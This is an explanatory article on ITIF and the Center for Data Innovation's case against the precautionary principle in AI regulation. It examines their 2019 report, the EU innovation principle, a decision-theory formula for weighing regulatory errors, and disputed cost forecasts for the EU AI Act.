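# ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation against the precautionary principle in AI policy

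## The think tank, the precautionary principle and the 2019 report

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology and economic policy. Its Center for Data Innovation covers data and artificial intelligence (AI). Both argue that governments do more harm than good when they regulate AI to prevent unproven harms. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, is the main statement of that view. Castro and McLaughlin argue against the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify restricting an activity before science has settled whether the harm is real.

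The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what "precaution" means. People who disagree about AI rules often have different versions of the principle in mind.

### The organisations and their funding

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for two decades. Castro joined in 2007 and succeeded him as president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). He was previously ITIF's vice president and founded the Center for Data Innovation. His official ITIF biography, *Daniel Castro*, also lists a master's degree in information security and work at the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, where he checked the security of federal computer systems. McLaughlin, a former ITIF research analyst, studied communication and data journalism, according to ITIF's *Michael McLaughlin*.

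The Center for Data Innovation is part of ITIF and has staff in Washington, London and Brussels. Its *About the Center* describes its supporters only as corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about sixty donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Uber. The list also includes the robot maker Boston Dynamics, drug companies, telephone companies, a railroad, a few family foundations and one anonymous donor. ITIF gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its budget comes from companies that build or sell AI. The list is also recent and does not show who paid for the work in 2019.

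Some of these donors clearly benefit from light regulation of technologies the 2019 report defends, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and facial recognition. Critics have emphasized this. After the Center published an estimate of what the European Union's AI Act would cost, The Next Web's opinion piece *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) listed ITIF board members who handled government affairs or public policy for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and others, and advised readers to be very skeptical of the Center's warnings. SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies, makes a more developed version of the criticism in *Innovation or irrelevance*, which describes ITIF and the Center as two members of a large network of company-funded groups. SOMO argues that when so many groups repeat the same warning about lost innovation, they make the industry's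 view look more widely shared than it is.

ITIF told SOMO that this was an "ad hominem attack" which evaded the substance of its analysis. It said it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money, and that it has criticised large technology companies and backed reforms they dislike. SOMO answers that each think tank may sincerely believe what it publishes, but that companies choose whom to fund and mostly choose organisations whose analysis will help them.

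Both accounts could be true. ITIF states among its first principles that innovation is "almost always a force for good", and that policy should nearly always lean towards encouraging it. An organisation that holds these principles will tend to oppose precautionary rules whoever funds it, and companies that dislike such rules will tend to find it worth supporting.

None of this settles whether the argument is right. If a rule makes medical software less accurate, it does so regardless of who funds the person pointing it out. Funding matters more for things a reader can't easily check, like which cases an author looked for and which they left out. The 2019 report relies mostly on chosen examples, so readers have reason to be more careful with it than with an argument based on data that anyone can reanalyze.

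### Weak and strong forms of precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing ...". This is the weak form of the principle, which rules out only one reason for inaction. A government that accepts it can still reject a measure that costs too much, and the text does not specify who has to prove what.

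The Wingspread Statement is stronger. Scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew it up in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than on the public. Its central passage omits the Rio conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective.

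The Wingspread statement leaves open whether an activity may proceed before it is proved safe. The strictest version of the strong form forbids the activity until its proponents have proved it safe. Four Minnesota legislators proposed a similar rule in 2018, in a bill that would have banned driverless cars until someone showed that they were safe.

Suppose a hospital wants to use software to read scans, and some doctors suspect, but cannot show, that it misses a rare and fatal disease. Under the weak form, a regulator may order an inexpensive check without waiting for a death. Under Wingspread, the hospital or the software's maker has to disprove the suspicion. Under the strictest version, the software stays off until one of them has done so.

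ITIF defines the principle in its strong form. Castro and McLaughlin write that those who propose a technology that may carry a risk "should bear the burden of proving it will not" do harm, and that if they can't, governments should limit its use until they can. This definition combines the Wingspread version with most of the strictest version and leaves out the weak form, found in Rio. Even if the report convinces readers that reversing the burden of proof is a bad idea, it doesn't give them a reason to reject Rio, and someone who favours low-cost safeguards under uncertainty can accept much of what Castro and McLaughlin write.

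The 2019 report accepts the strong form of the precautionary principle for nuclear power, because the consequences of a mistake can be catastrophic. This is a large concession, since the case against precaution in AI then relies on AI being unlike nuclear power. The report addresses that question only briefly, dismissing Elon Musk's warnings about advanced AI as nonsense. For most technologies it favors what it calls the innovation principle, under which government encourages new technology by default and regulates case by case.

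### Eleven policies in three groups

Most of the report catalogues laws and proposals it describes as precautionary. It sorts eleven of them by how dangerous each one implies AI to be.

| How the policy treats AI | Policy | An example from the report | The worry behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too dangerous to allow | Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Letter to the UN from 116 company founders, 2017 | Larger and faster wars |
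| | Ban on government facial recognition | American Civil Liberties Union's call for a police moratorium | Surveillance, biased policing, stolen data |
| | Ban on driverless cars | Taxi trade group's call for a 50-year ban in New York, 2017 | Jobs, safety |
| | Ban on delivery robots | San Francisco's temporary ban on most sidewalks, 2017 | Sidewalk space, jobs |
| Too dangerous unless proven safe | Federal algorithm safety board | Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal, 2017 | Harm from unreviewed algorithms |
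| | Phased-in autonomous trucks | Temporary permits, an idea of the International Transport Forum | Jobs |
| | Drone permits | Federal waivers for night flights and deliveries | Air safety |
| Too dangerous without strict rules | Consent for biometric data | Illinois law of 2008 | Privacy |
| | Limits on driverless cars | Police escorts for road tests in New York, at the company's expense | Safety |
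| | Explainability | EU right to information about an automated decision's logic | Bias, lack of accountability |
| | Human review | EU right not to face a purely automated decision | Errors without recourse |

The middle group fits the definition best. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, which matches the strong form almost word for word. ITIF objects to this proposal and to similar ones from Shneiderman and others. It argues that nobody has a good way to decide which algorithms are important enough to need review, and that government control over the software that ranks news and social media posts would threaten free speech. It also argues that a special safety board would give the public the impression that algorithms are dangerous in themselves, when most of them do things like recommend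 films.

Castro and McLaughlin also object that existing regulators can already do the job. Their example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees AI in medical devices, such as a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. But the FDA reviews many medical devices before they reach patients and requires makers to show that they are safe. Castro and McLaughlin want the agency to lighten that process for lower-risk software, but they don't propose to abolish it. So they seem to accept something close to the strong form of the precautionary principle in medicine, and they object to extending it to AI as a whole.

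Other entries fit the definition poorly. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, suggested permits for autonomous trucks to slow their arrival and to raise money for drivers who lose their jobs. Proving the trucks safe would not address the job losses, and if anything, trucks that work better would replace more drivers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take human lives "morally repugnant", an objection in principle that no amount of testing would resolve. ITIF replies that a ban on such weapons would slow AI research, because defence agencies pay for much of it and a self-driving tank shares a lot of software with a self-driving car. That may well be true, but it does not address Guterres's moral objection.

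The Illinois biometric law is another case that is hard to classify as precautionary. Companies there need a person's written consent before they record a fingerprint or face scan, and people can sue companies that don't get it. Castro and McLaughlin object that a mother sued the Six Flags amusement parks for scanning her son's thumbprint for a season pass, although the scan had done him no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs under the law need not show harm. The report assumes that the only wrong would be some later misuse of the thumbprint, such as identity theft. On that view, the law is precautionary and ITIF's complaint has more force. But if taking a child's thumbprint without permission is already a wrong, the law punishes something that has happened and has little to do with precaution.

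The argument against making inventors prove safety applies to perhaps three or four of the eleven policies. Opposing the rest requires separate arguments about jobs, privacy or war, which the report supplies unevenly.

### From rule to harm: two worked cases

ITIF then names ten harms that such policies cause: slower and more expensive development, less innovation, lower-quality AI, less adoption, slower economic growth, fewer consumer options, higher prices, worse consumer experiences, fewer social benefits, and weaker competitiveness and national security. These harms overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Lower adoption is a large part of why growth slows and prices stay high, and rules on consent for facial recognition appear under three headings.

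Castro and McLaughlin give enough detail on two of the ten to show how a rule would lead to the damage. The first is lower-quality AI, which they attribute to explainability rules. They argue that the most accurate systems often combine so many variables, in such complicated ways, that even their developers can't say why they gave a particular answer. An operator who must explain each decision will therefore use fewer variables and simpler methods, and will get worse answers.

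Their example is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the health records of 700,000 patients. It used hundreds of variables, such as test results, to predict which diseases a patient would develop, and it did extremely well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. The researchers could check its accuracy by waiting to see who fell ill, but they could not easily explain how it had arrived at any one prediction. On this argument, a strict explainability rule would force a hospital to give up a tool that works.

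Castro and McLaughlin mention a counterexample. In 2018 the British company DeepMind built a system that reads eye scans and also gives doctors a map of the features it has found, such as hemorrhages. They answer that one of the world's leading AI companies needed nearly two years to build it, so it is no evidence that everyone else could do the same easily. That is reasonable, but it implies that the conflict between accuracy and explanation depends partly on money and skill, and so may shrink as methods improve.

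A weaker point in the example is its lack of any comparison. To measure how an explainability rule would affect disease prediction at Mount Sinai, one would have to train a simpler, explainable model on the same records and count how many more diseases it missed. ITIF doesn't have that number, which might be large or close to zero. The effect also depends heavily on the rule. The EU right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and probably doesn't cover a prediction that a doctor weighs before acting. But the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, wanted public agencies in fields including health care to stop using opaque systems altogether, and a rule like that would keep Deep Patient out of a public hospital.

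In the second case, requiring human review lowers AI adoption. Firms buy AI because it is faster and cheaper than people, so requiring people to review its work removes the reason to buy it. To show how much is at stake, ITIF cites a test of contract-review software from LawGeex. Twenty lawyers and the software each looked for risks in the same five non-disclosure agreements. The lawyers averaged 92 minutes and 85 percent accuracy, while the software took 26 seconds and was 94 percent accurate.

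The argument again depends on explainability, because a person who reviews a decision has to understand it, and understanding a complex system takes time and expertise. A firm can use sophisticated AI and risk a lawsuit for failing to explain its decisions, use simple AI that does less, or use no AI. Castro and McLaughlin think firms can't keep making the first choice, which leaves the two that make the economy less productive.

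In the LawGeex figures, the software is a little over 200 times faster than the lawyers. The figures don't measure how a right to human review would affect that advantage, which depends on how many decisions a person has to review. If a lawyer must redo every batch of contracts, the saving disappears. If people ask for a review in one case out of a hundred, and each review takes the full 92 minutes, the lawyer's time averages about 55 seconds per batch. With the software's 26 seconds, the total is still under a minute and a half. Depending on its wording, the right could therefore eliminate almost all of the time saved or almost none of it. Contract review is also probably a poor example, since the EU right protects individuals from automated decisions about themselves, and a confidentiality agreement between two companies does not usually involve such a decision.

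### What sort of evidence this is

The report relies on examples throughout, and the Deep Patient and LawGeex cases are typical. Some of its examples come close to a real comparison between places with different rules. Because Illinois and Texas have biometric laws, Google kept people there from using an app, available elsewhere, that matches a user's face to a famous painting. Nest left a face-recognition feature out of the doorbells it sold in Illinois. Iceland, with looser drone rules than the United States, had already seen thousands of drone deliveries. Defenders of the rules should admit that, as these cases show, rules change what companies offer.

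These examples are far from a systematic comparison of regulated and unregulated places, which ITIF doesn't attempt. That would require measuring both gains and losses in all the states with a biometric law and in a matching set without one. The Illinois examples include the missing doorbell feature but not whatever benefit people in Illinois got from companies having to ask before scanning their faces.

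ITIF also points to bans on genetically modified crops, which some countries imposed even though scientists almost unanimously consider the crops safe. According to ITIF, the bans raised food prices, turned forest into farmland, reduced the income of small African farmers, and contributed to thousands of deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. The report's other main analogy is the RFID chip, a tag that transmits data by radio. In the early 2000s, privacy advocates wanted to keep these chips out of government identity documents, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that they would turn passports into "terrorist beacons". The US put the chips in its passports anyway, and the feared tracking did not happen.

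The crop case is more serious because it describes a restriction that led to deaths. But in both cases the fears were wrong, as they were in the report's smaller examples, early motor cars and the Sony Walkman. A list of false alarms can't show how common false alarms are, and an opponent could compile an equally long list of warnings that proved right, starting with asbestos and leaded petrol. Sometimes, too, a fear doesn't come true because it led people to prevent the harm. According to the report itself, Google responded to complaints about Street View by blurring license plates and lowering its cameras so that they would not see through people's windows. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the complaints had been baseless.

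Castro and McLaughlin use company forecasts to show how much is at stake. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers predicted that AI could raise world economic output by 14 percent by 2030, and the chipmaker Intel, with the research firm Strategy Analytics, put the value of an economy of driverless vehicles at $7 trillion by 2050. Even if these forecasts are right, they measure only the value of the technology. The cost of a rule is that value multiplied by the share of it that the rule destroys or delays, and ITIF never estimates that share. A rule that held back one hundredth of PricewaterhouseCoopers' 14 percent would cost 0.14 percent of world output, while one that held back half would cost 7 percent.

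## The innovation principle and the question of which mistake costs more

The phrase "innovation principle" had been in use in Brussels for five years when ITIF published its report. In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve multinational companies wrote to the heads of the EU institutions. *Looking for real transparency* (2013), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes their complaint that regulators were avoiding technological risk instead of balancing it. The executives asked the EU to consider the effect on innovation whenever it drew up precautionary legislation. Kurt Bock ran BASF, a chemical company and one of the twelve. In the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014), he wrote that members of the European Risk Forum, a Brussels think tank, had devised the principle, and that precaution should still come first where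 there was "real danger and unacceptable risk".

In 2015, BusinessEurope, the Forum and the European Round Table of Industrialists extended the request from precautionary laws to every EU policy or regulatory proposal. In their joint statement, *Better Framework for Innovation*, they asked for the impact on innovation to be "fully assessed and addressed". The three groups argued that a regulator who looks only at the risks of a new product overlooks the risks of whatever people would use instead. They also complained of "defensive R&D", research that companies do to satisfy regulators rather than to discover anything.

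EU officials took up the idea quickly. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018), the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, endorsed it on the day the joint statement came out, and ministers from the member states included it in formal conclusions in May 2016. Some governments wanted those conclusions to protect the precautionary principle too, but the ministers only "recall" it in a footnote. The Commission then wrote the innovation principle into its instructions for preparing laws, and said in 2018 that it would apply the principle to any new rules for AI.

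Renda and Simonelli (2019) reviewed the innovation principle for the Commission in *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle*. Research Professional News reported that they found no clear legal basis or widely accepted definition for it, and that many officials had not heard of it. The Commission has kept using it, however, and the think tank CEPS (2026) examined 219 of the Commission's impact assessments to see how officials had applied it.

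Corporate Europe Observatory calls the innovation principle an industry invention for weakening precaution. At a meeting in March 2015, the Forum told Commission officials that REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, should trigger the principle. The Forum's members included Dow, BASF, Chevron, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris. Dirk Hudig, the Forum's chair, said the tobacco companies had played no part in launching or promoting the principle, but the Observatory found British American Tobacco on the attendance list of at least one meeting about it in 2017.

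This is good evidence of what the companies wanted, but what they got depends on how officials read "fully assessed and addressed". Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, distinguishes two readings in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). Kaivanto suggests that on a conservative reading, lawmakers only have to count all of a rule's costs, including what people lose when a useful product arrives late or never. The weak form of precaution requires much the same count, because it already calls for cost-effective measures. But "addressed" could also mean that lawmakers must prevent every loss to innovation, which would put innovation ahead of whatever the rule was meant to protect.

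The EU version also has free-market critics. The IEA's *A British Innovation Principle* (2021) objects that the EU principle mixes general support for innovation with industrial policy, in which officials try to pick the technologies of the future.

### ITIF's version and permissionless innovation

The EU's innovation principle is a step in drafting laws, and a law that has gone through it can still be strict. ITIF's principle of the same name is a presumption about whether to pass a law at all. Castro and McLaughlin argue that most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should leave those risks to market forces, lawsuits and existing law where they can. They accept new rules if these can reasonably be expected not to suffice and the potential harm is "more than minor". Their model is early American internet policy. They use Europe as their example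 of the opposite approach, although EU ministers had endorsed an innovation principle almost three years earlier.

ITIF's position is close to permissionless innovation, which Adam Thierer popularised in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, a book that Castro and McLaughlin cite. Thierer argues that people should be free to try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and that society should deal with other problems as they arise. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he treats the innovation principle and permissionless innovation as two names for one idea. A review article, *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020), counts them as separate approaches, with some justification.

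ITIF sets a lower bar for regulation, since showing that a harm is more than minor is easier than making a compelling case that it is serious. It also gives government more to do, such as retraining workers, and Castro and McLaughlin say outright that they are not proposing libertarianism.

On particular technologies, though, Thierer can be more cautious than ITIF. He would generally reserve the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test and some police profiling algorithms may too. ITIF lists a ban on autonomous weapons among eleven policies it considers misguided, and it also opposes a ban on police facial recognition.

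### What ITIF would do instead

If governments don't demand proof of safety in advance, they need some other way to deal with harm. ITIF's main proposal is algorithmic accountability, which makes the company or agency that deploys an AI system (the operator) liable, rather than the developer. A regulator would ask whether the system injured consumers, whether the operator had sufficient controls to verify that the system worked as intended, and whether the operator put the harm right. Penalties would rise with the operator's negligence and the severity of the harm.

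A bank whose software wrongly rejected loan applicants would pay little or nothing if it had tested the software, caught the error and reconsidered the applications, but would pay heavily if it had never checked and let the rejections stand. ITIF would hold the operator responsible because the operator decides how to use the system and already has to obey laws such as those against discrimination in hiring.

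That seems right when the mistake lies in how the bank used the software. It is less convincing when the fault is in the software itself, which the developer can find but a small bank may not be able to. The proposal also depends on people being able to notice the harm, trace it to one operator and undo it, and on the operator being able to afford the penalty. A fine can't do much to deter a company from a risk so large that the damage would bankrupt it anyway.

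The proposal's controls make it partly preventive. For police facial recognition, ITIF recommends impact assessments, tests for lower accuracy on some races or genders, and a high confidence threshold for declaring a match (Amazon advises police to use 99 percent with its product). A police force would do all of this before anyone had shown harm. Much of ITIF's disagreement with weak precaution is therefore about who chooses the safeguards and whether the state can require them in advance.

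ITIF makes four other recommendations:

- **Pilot programmes.** Its example is a six-month trial in Hungary, Latvia and Greece of software that watches travellers' faces for 38 subtle gestures while they answer questions at the border. During the trial, the software could not stop anyone from crossing.
- **Help for displaced workers.** Governments should move people into new jobs, as the Scandinavian countries try to do, and not slow automation to save the old ones.
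- **Equal standards for AI and humans.** Access Now, a human rights group, calculated that facial recognition with 99.9 percent accuracy would misidentify 76,000 of the 76 million people who arrived in the United States in 2016. ITIF replies that one also has to ask how many people human officers would misidentify.
- **Rules by sector.** ITIF thinks that one agency for all algorithmic decisions makes no more sense than one agency for all human decisions.

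Castro (2023), in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, developed these ideas into advice for policymakers who have decided to regulate. Some of the ten principles repeat the 2019 report. One addition is that Castro prefers rules about performance to rules about process. For example, he would have a regulator require lenders to show that their credit scores are accurate for every protected group, rather than tell them to train their models on diverse data. He also wants a narrow legal definition of AI, because an early draft of the EU AI Act would probably have covered Microsoft Excel. He opposes exemptions for small firms, arguing that if a rule is too burdensome for them, lawmakers should lighten it for everyone.

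The most important addition is that the benefits of a rule should outweigh its costs, including indirect costs such as lost investment. Castro criticises the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, which considered recruitment software that the law might keep off the market and concluded that the right to non-discrimination "prevails over the loss of economic activity". He replies that such software might make hiring less discriminatory, so a rule against it could damage the right it was supposed to protect. This is a good reply because it works even for someone who gives no weight to the economic loss, but it needs evidence that the software is fairer than the recruiters it would replace.

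### A formula for two kinds of mistake

A regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous can make a mistaken restriction, limiting something harmless, or a mistaken permission, allowing something harmful. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a standard method for making decisions from unreliable evidence, to work out when to risk each one. The regulator should restrict when

likelihood ratio > (probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (extra cost of mistaken restriction ÷ extra cost of mistaken permission)

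The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. The "extra" cost of a mistake is how much worse things turn out than if the regulator had decided correctly.

This example uses invented numbers. Before any testing, a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. A safety study then gives it a score. Harmless technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Kaivanto uses d′ for the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, so here d′ = 1. This is modest evidence, since a harmful technology would outscore a harmless one only about three times in four. When d′ = 1, the cutoff score is 0.5 plus the natural logarithm of the formula's right-hand side.

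| Cost of mistaken permission, relative to mistaken restriction | Likelihood ratio needed | Cutoff score | Harmful technologies restricted | Harmless technologies restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 2.7 | 4.5% | 0.35% |
| 9 times as high | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.009 | −4.2 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

When the two mistakes do equal damage, the regulator permits the technology unless the evidence of harm is strong. This policy lets through more than 95 percent of the harmful technologies, but it still minimizes the expected damage because nine in ten technologies are harmless and the study is weak. When mistaken permission does nine times as much damage as mistaken restriction, the cutoff falls halfway between the average study results for harmless and harmful technologies. When it does a thousand times as much, the regulator restricts the technology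 almost regardless of what the study finds.

In the last case the regulator has no reason to wait for the study, and Kaivanto identifies this case with the weak precautionary principle. The weak innovation principle applies at the other extreme, where the regulator should permit the technology whatever the study finds. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. With Kaivanto's illustrative tolerance, the regulator in this example would restrict without waiting once mistaken permission was a little over 200 times as bad as mistaken restriction. It would permit without waiting once mistaken restriction was about 2.6 times as bad as mistaken permission. The thresholds differ because the example starts from the assumption that the technology is probably harmless.

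So the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Both apply the same rule with different numbers, and a regulator can consistently apply precaution to one technology and the innovation principle to another. They stop being compatible for anyone who treats a loss of safety or innovation as infinitely bad, because that settles the answer whatever the evidence.

The harm from a mistake also depends on the type of restriction. Banning a technology that turns out to be harmless does more harm than a cheap inspection, although an inspection that misses a danger prevents very little harm. Kaivanto also counts a restriction's side effects. When governments phased out CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, some of the substitutes cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. ITIF accuses regulators of ignoring this kind of effect. Mistaken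 permission does more harm when what is permitted is irreversible, because it removes the chance to decide later with better evidence.

Kaivanto admits that interest groups will dispute all of these numbers, and distrust of science makes the dispute worse. For people who think the studies are worthless, d′ is zero, so they can rely only on their prior beliefs about risk and cost. Some of them will want to remove every restriction on AI and others will want to shut it down, and no new study will change their minds.

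### Whether ITIF is the mirror image of strict precaution

Kaivanto describes ITIF's principle as a mirror image of the strictest precautionary principle, not as one of the weak forms. A real mirror image would forbid any restriction until someone had proved that the technology would do harm, and Castro and McLaughlin don't demand that. They accept some regulation, and their exception for nuclear power rests on a judgement about how much harm mistaken permission would do, which is the kind of judgement Kaivanto's formula requires. They would have no reason to make that exception if they put innovation above every other value.

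Some of the report's language supports Kaivanto. Castro and McLaughlin urge American policymakers to "thoroughly reject" the precautionary principle, and write that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. Read literally, this would rule out acting on any uncertain risk. But the report's detailed account of the innovation principle is milder than these slogans, and is more fairly compared to the Wingspread statement with the burden of proof moved to whoever proposes a rule.

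ITIF's reason for the nuclear exception would apply equally to any AI system that could fail as badly as a reactor. ITIF doesn't say how probable a catastrophe has to be before the exception applies, so two people could accept its principle and still disagree about advanced AI. Even on nuclear power, opponents of precaution agree less than the report implies. Thierer accepts some limits on nuclear power, but in the same essay he cites J. Storrs Hall's argument that regulation stopped the American nuclear industry from learning by experience.

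### The charge of a false choice

Gilad Rosner, of the Internet of Things Privacy Forum, and Vian Bakir, of Bangor University, argue in *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* (2021) that opponents of regulation caricature precaution as hostility to technology and then offer a false choice between regulation and innovation. Their main example is the draft EU AI Act, according to a summary in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*. The draft would have banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, but for many others relied on voluntary codes of conduct and transparency, which supporters of permissionless innovation also recommend.

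ITIF's best reply is that it never offered that choice. Castro and McLaughlin object to policies because they create unnecessary barriers, "not because they create regulation", and they call it completely legitimate to regulate driverless cars for safety. They claim that precautionary rules have drawbacks. The draft AI Act doesn't refute this, because a law can combine bans with voluntary codes and still do more harm than good.

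The charge of caricature is harder to answer. Castro and McLaughlin define precaution only in its strong form, and they divide people into those who support AI and those who oppose it. Even a post on the blog that published Thierer's essay *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017) concedes that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as critics suggest. Rosner and Bakir are not entirely fair either. They say permissionless innovation treats government regulation as the enemy of innovation, which isn't true of ITIF's version.

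### Why general-purpose models don't fit the formula

To apply Kaivanto's formula, a regulator has to specify a particular use of a technology and a particular restriction, then estimate the cost of each mistake. A regulator can do this for software that reads eye scans. But a general-purpose AI model can write text, fake a video, make phone calls and carry out tasks on any system connected to the internet. Some of its users will be careless or criminal, and they may combine it with other tools. Kaivanto argues that nobody can list all the uses of such a model or all the possible restrictions on it, or therefore calculate what the mistakes would cost.

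For the same reason, Kaivanto doubts that a regulatory sandbox could work for these models. In a sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. This keeps the harm from mistakes small while the regulator learns about the product. Castro recommended sandboxes in 2023, and the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit a specific application of a general-purpose model, but not the model itself, which people can run on their own computers and pass across borders.

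Kaivanto may be asking for more precision than a regulator needs. In the worked example, the decision is the same whether mistaken permission is 300 or 3,000 times as harmful as mistaken restriction, so a rough lower bound would be enough. But even a rough bound requires some agreement about the worst plausible outcome, and there is very little for general-purpose models. ITIF's preference for rules by sector avoids this problem when the harm falls within one sector, because a medical or transport regulator can estimate its cost. It works less well for a model that helps someone attack hospitals, banks and power companies at once, since no single sector's regulator would be responsible for the model.

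## What precautionary rules cost: forecasts and observed results

Kaivanto's formula requires a figure for the damage a mistaken restriction does, which the 2019 report did not give. In 2021, Center for Data Innovation analyst Benjamin Mueller tried to supply one by forecasting what the European Commission's newly proposed AI Act would cost. The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those for listed sensitive uses such as deciding who gets into a school.

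Mueller forecasts in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that compliance would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Compliance for one high-risk product would cost a small firm up to €400,000. The €31 billion estimate excludes indirect losses, such as slower productivity growth and founders moving abroad.

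### How the €31 billion adds up

Mueller took the main input from a study by CEPS and two consultancies for the Commission. They estimated that a firm starting with none of the required safeguards would face compliance costs of 17 percent. CEPS thinks Mueller multiplied this by an upper estimate of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic fits, since €31 billion is 17 percent of about €180 billion.

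CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects that the main costs fall only on high-risk systems. CEPS's study assumed that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent. At 10 percent, this correction alone cuts the forecast by nine tenths.

| Share of AI investment that bears the 17 percent cost | Where the share comes from | Cost over five years |
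|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by the Center's forecast | €31 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's estimate of the economy exposed | €11 billion |
| 15% | Top of the Commission's range | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | CEPS's assumption | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | Bottom of the Commission's range | €1.6 billion |

The 35 percent comes from Mueller's reply to the Commission, which had made the same objection. He told Tech Monitor that sectors with high-risk uses produce up to 35 percent of the EU's output and that the Commission's 10 percent was arbitrary. He expected the share to grow because the definitions were vague and regulators could add to the list. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), he said the whole debate depends on what fraction of systems counts as high-risk.

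He is right about that, and CEPS concedes that researchers could challenge its 10 percent estimate. But his own figure of 35 percent gives a cost of about €11 billion. The cost would reach €31 billion only if every AI system in Europe were high-risk.

Even 35 percent is probably too high, because the Act lists particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, the draft covered software that assesses students or decides admissions, but not software that draws up timetables. But AI spending may be concentrated in sectors with many listed uses, such as finance and health, which would raise the share. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects high-risk uses to be a small minority. He also calls the categories crude and warns that the Commission's power to extend them could deter investors.

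CEPS's second objection is that most firms already meet some of the requirements. A company that sells medical software, for example, has to check its accuracy anyway or it will lose customers. Mueller replied that, if so, nobody needs the law. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. Both sides are describing the same trade-off, in which the law costs less but also changes less when more firms already comply. It could still be worth having if it changed the behaviour of a careless minority.

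The investment forecast has the same problem as the €31 billion figure. If a 17 percent cost on every system reduces investment by 20 percent, then an average cost of 1.7 percent across all systems should reduce it by about 2 percent. Investment in high-risk systems could still fall by a fifth, and these include some of the most valuable uses of AI, such as diagnosis.

The small-firm figure is better supported. It appears to combine two costs from the CEPS study, up to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system (the documented procedures a firm uses to check its products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Mueller concluded that the total would take about 40 percent of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million. That implies profits of about €1 million, so from the second year the maintenance cost would take closer to 7 percent.

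A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the estimate was for a company with 100 employees and no quality system, which would be "truly exceptional". Mueller answered that if established firms already have these systems, the rule protects them from newcomers who don't. This is one of his better points, because a startup is the sort of firm that would have to pay the full amount, and CEPS itself accepts that these costs matter for small firms.

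Like the Center, Haataja and Bryson doubted the Commission's figures. They spent most of their analysis in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* explaining and criticising those figures, and asked the Commission for more detail.

### Why the forecast remains untested

Mueller's five years ended in 2025, before the high-risk duties applied. The law was published in July 2024, applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Some duties began on 2 August 2026 (El Español, 2026, *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase*). But an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had just postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

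Nobody can compare the forecast with what firms actually paid. The law has also changed since the 2021 draft, whose cost Mueller estimated, because legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The postponement has disappointed some critics who agree with ITIF that the Act is too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 changes only postponed them.

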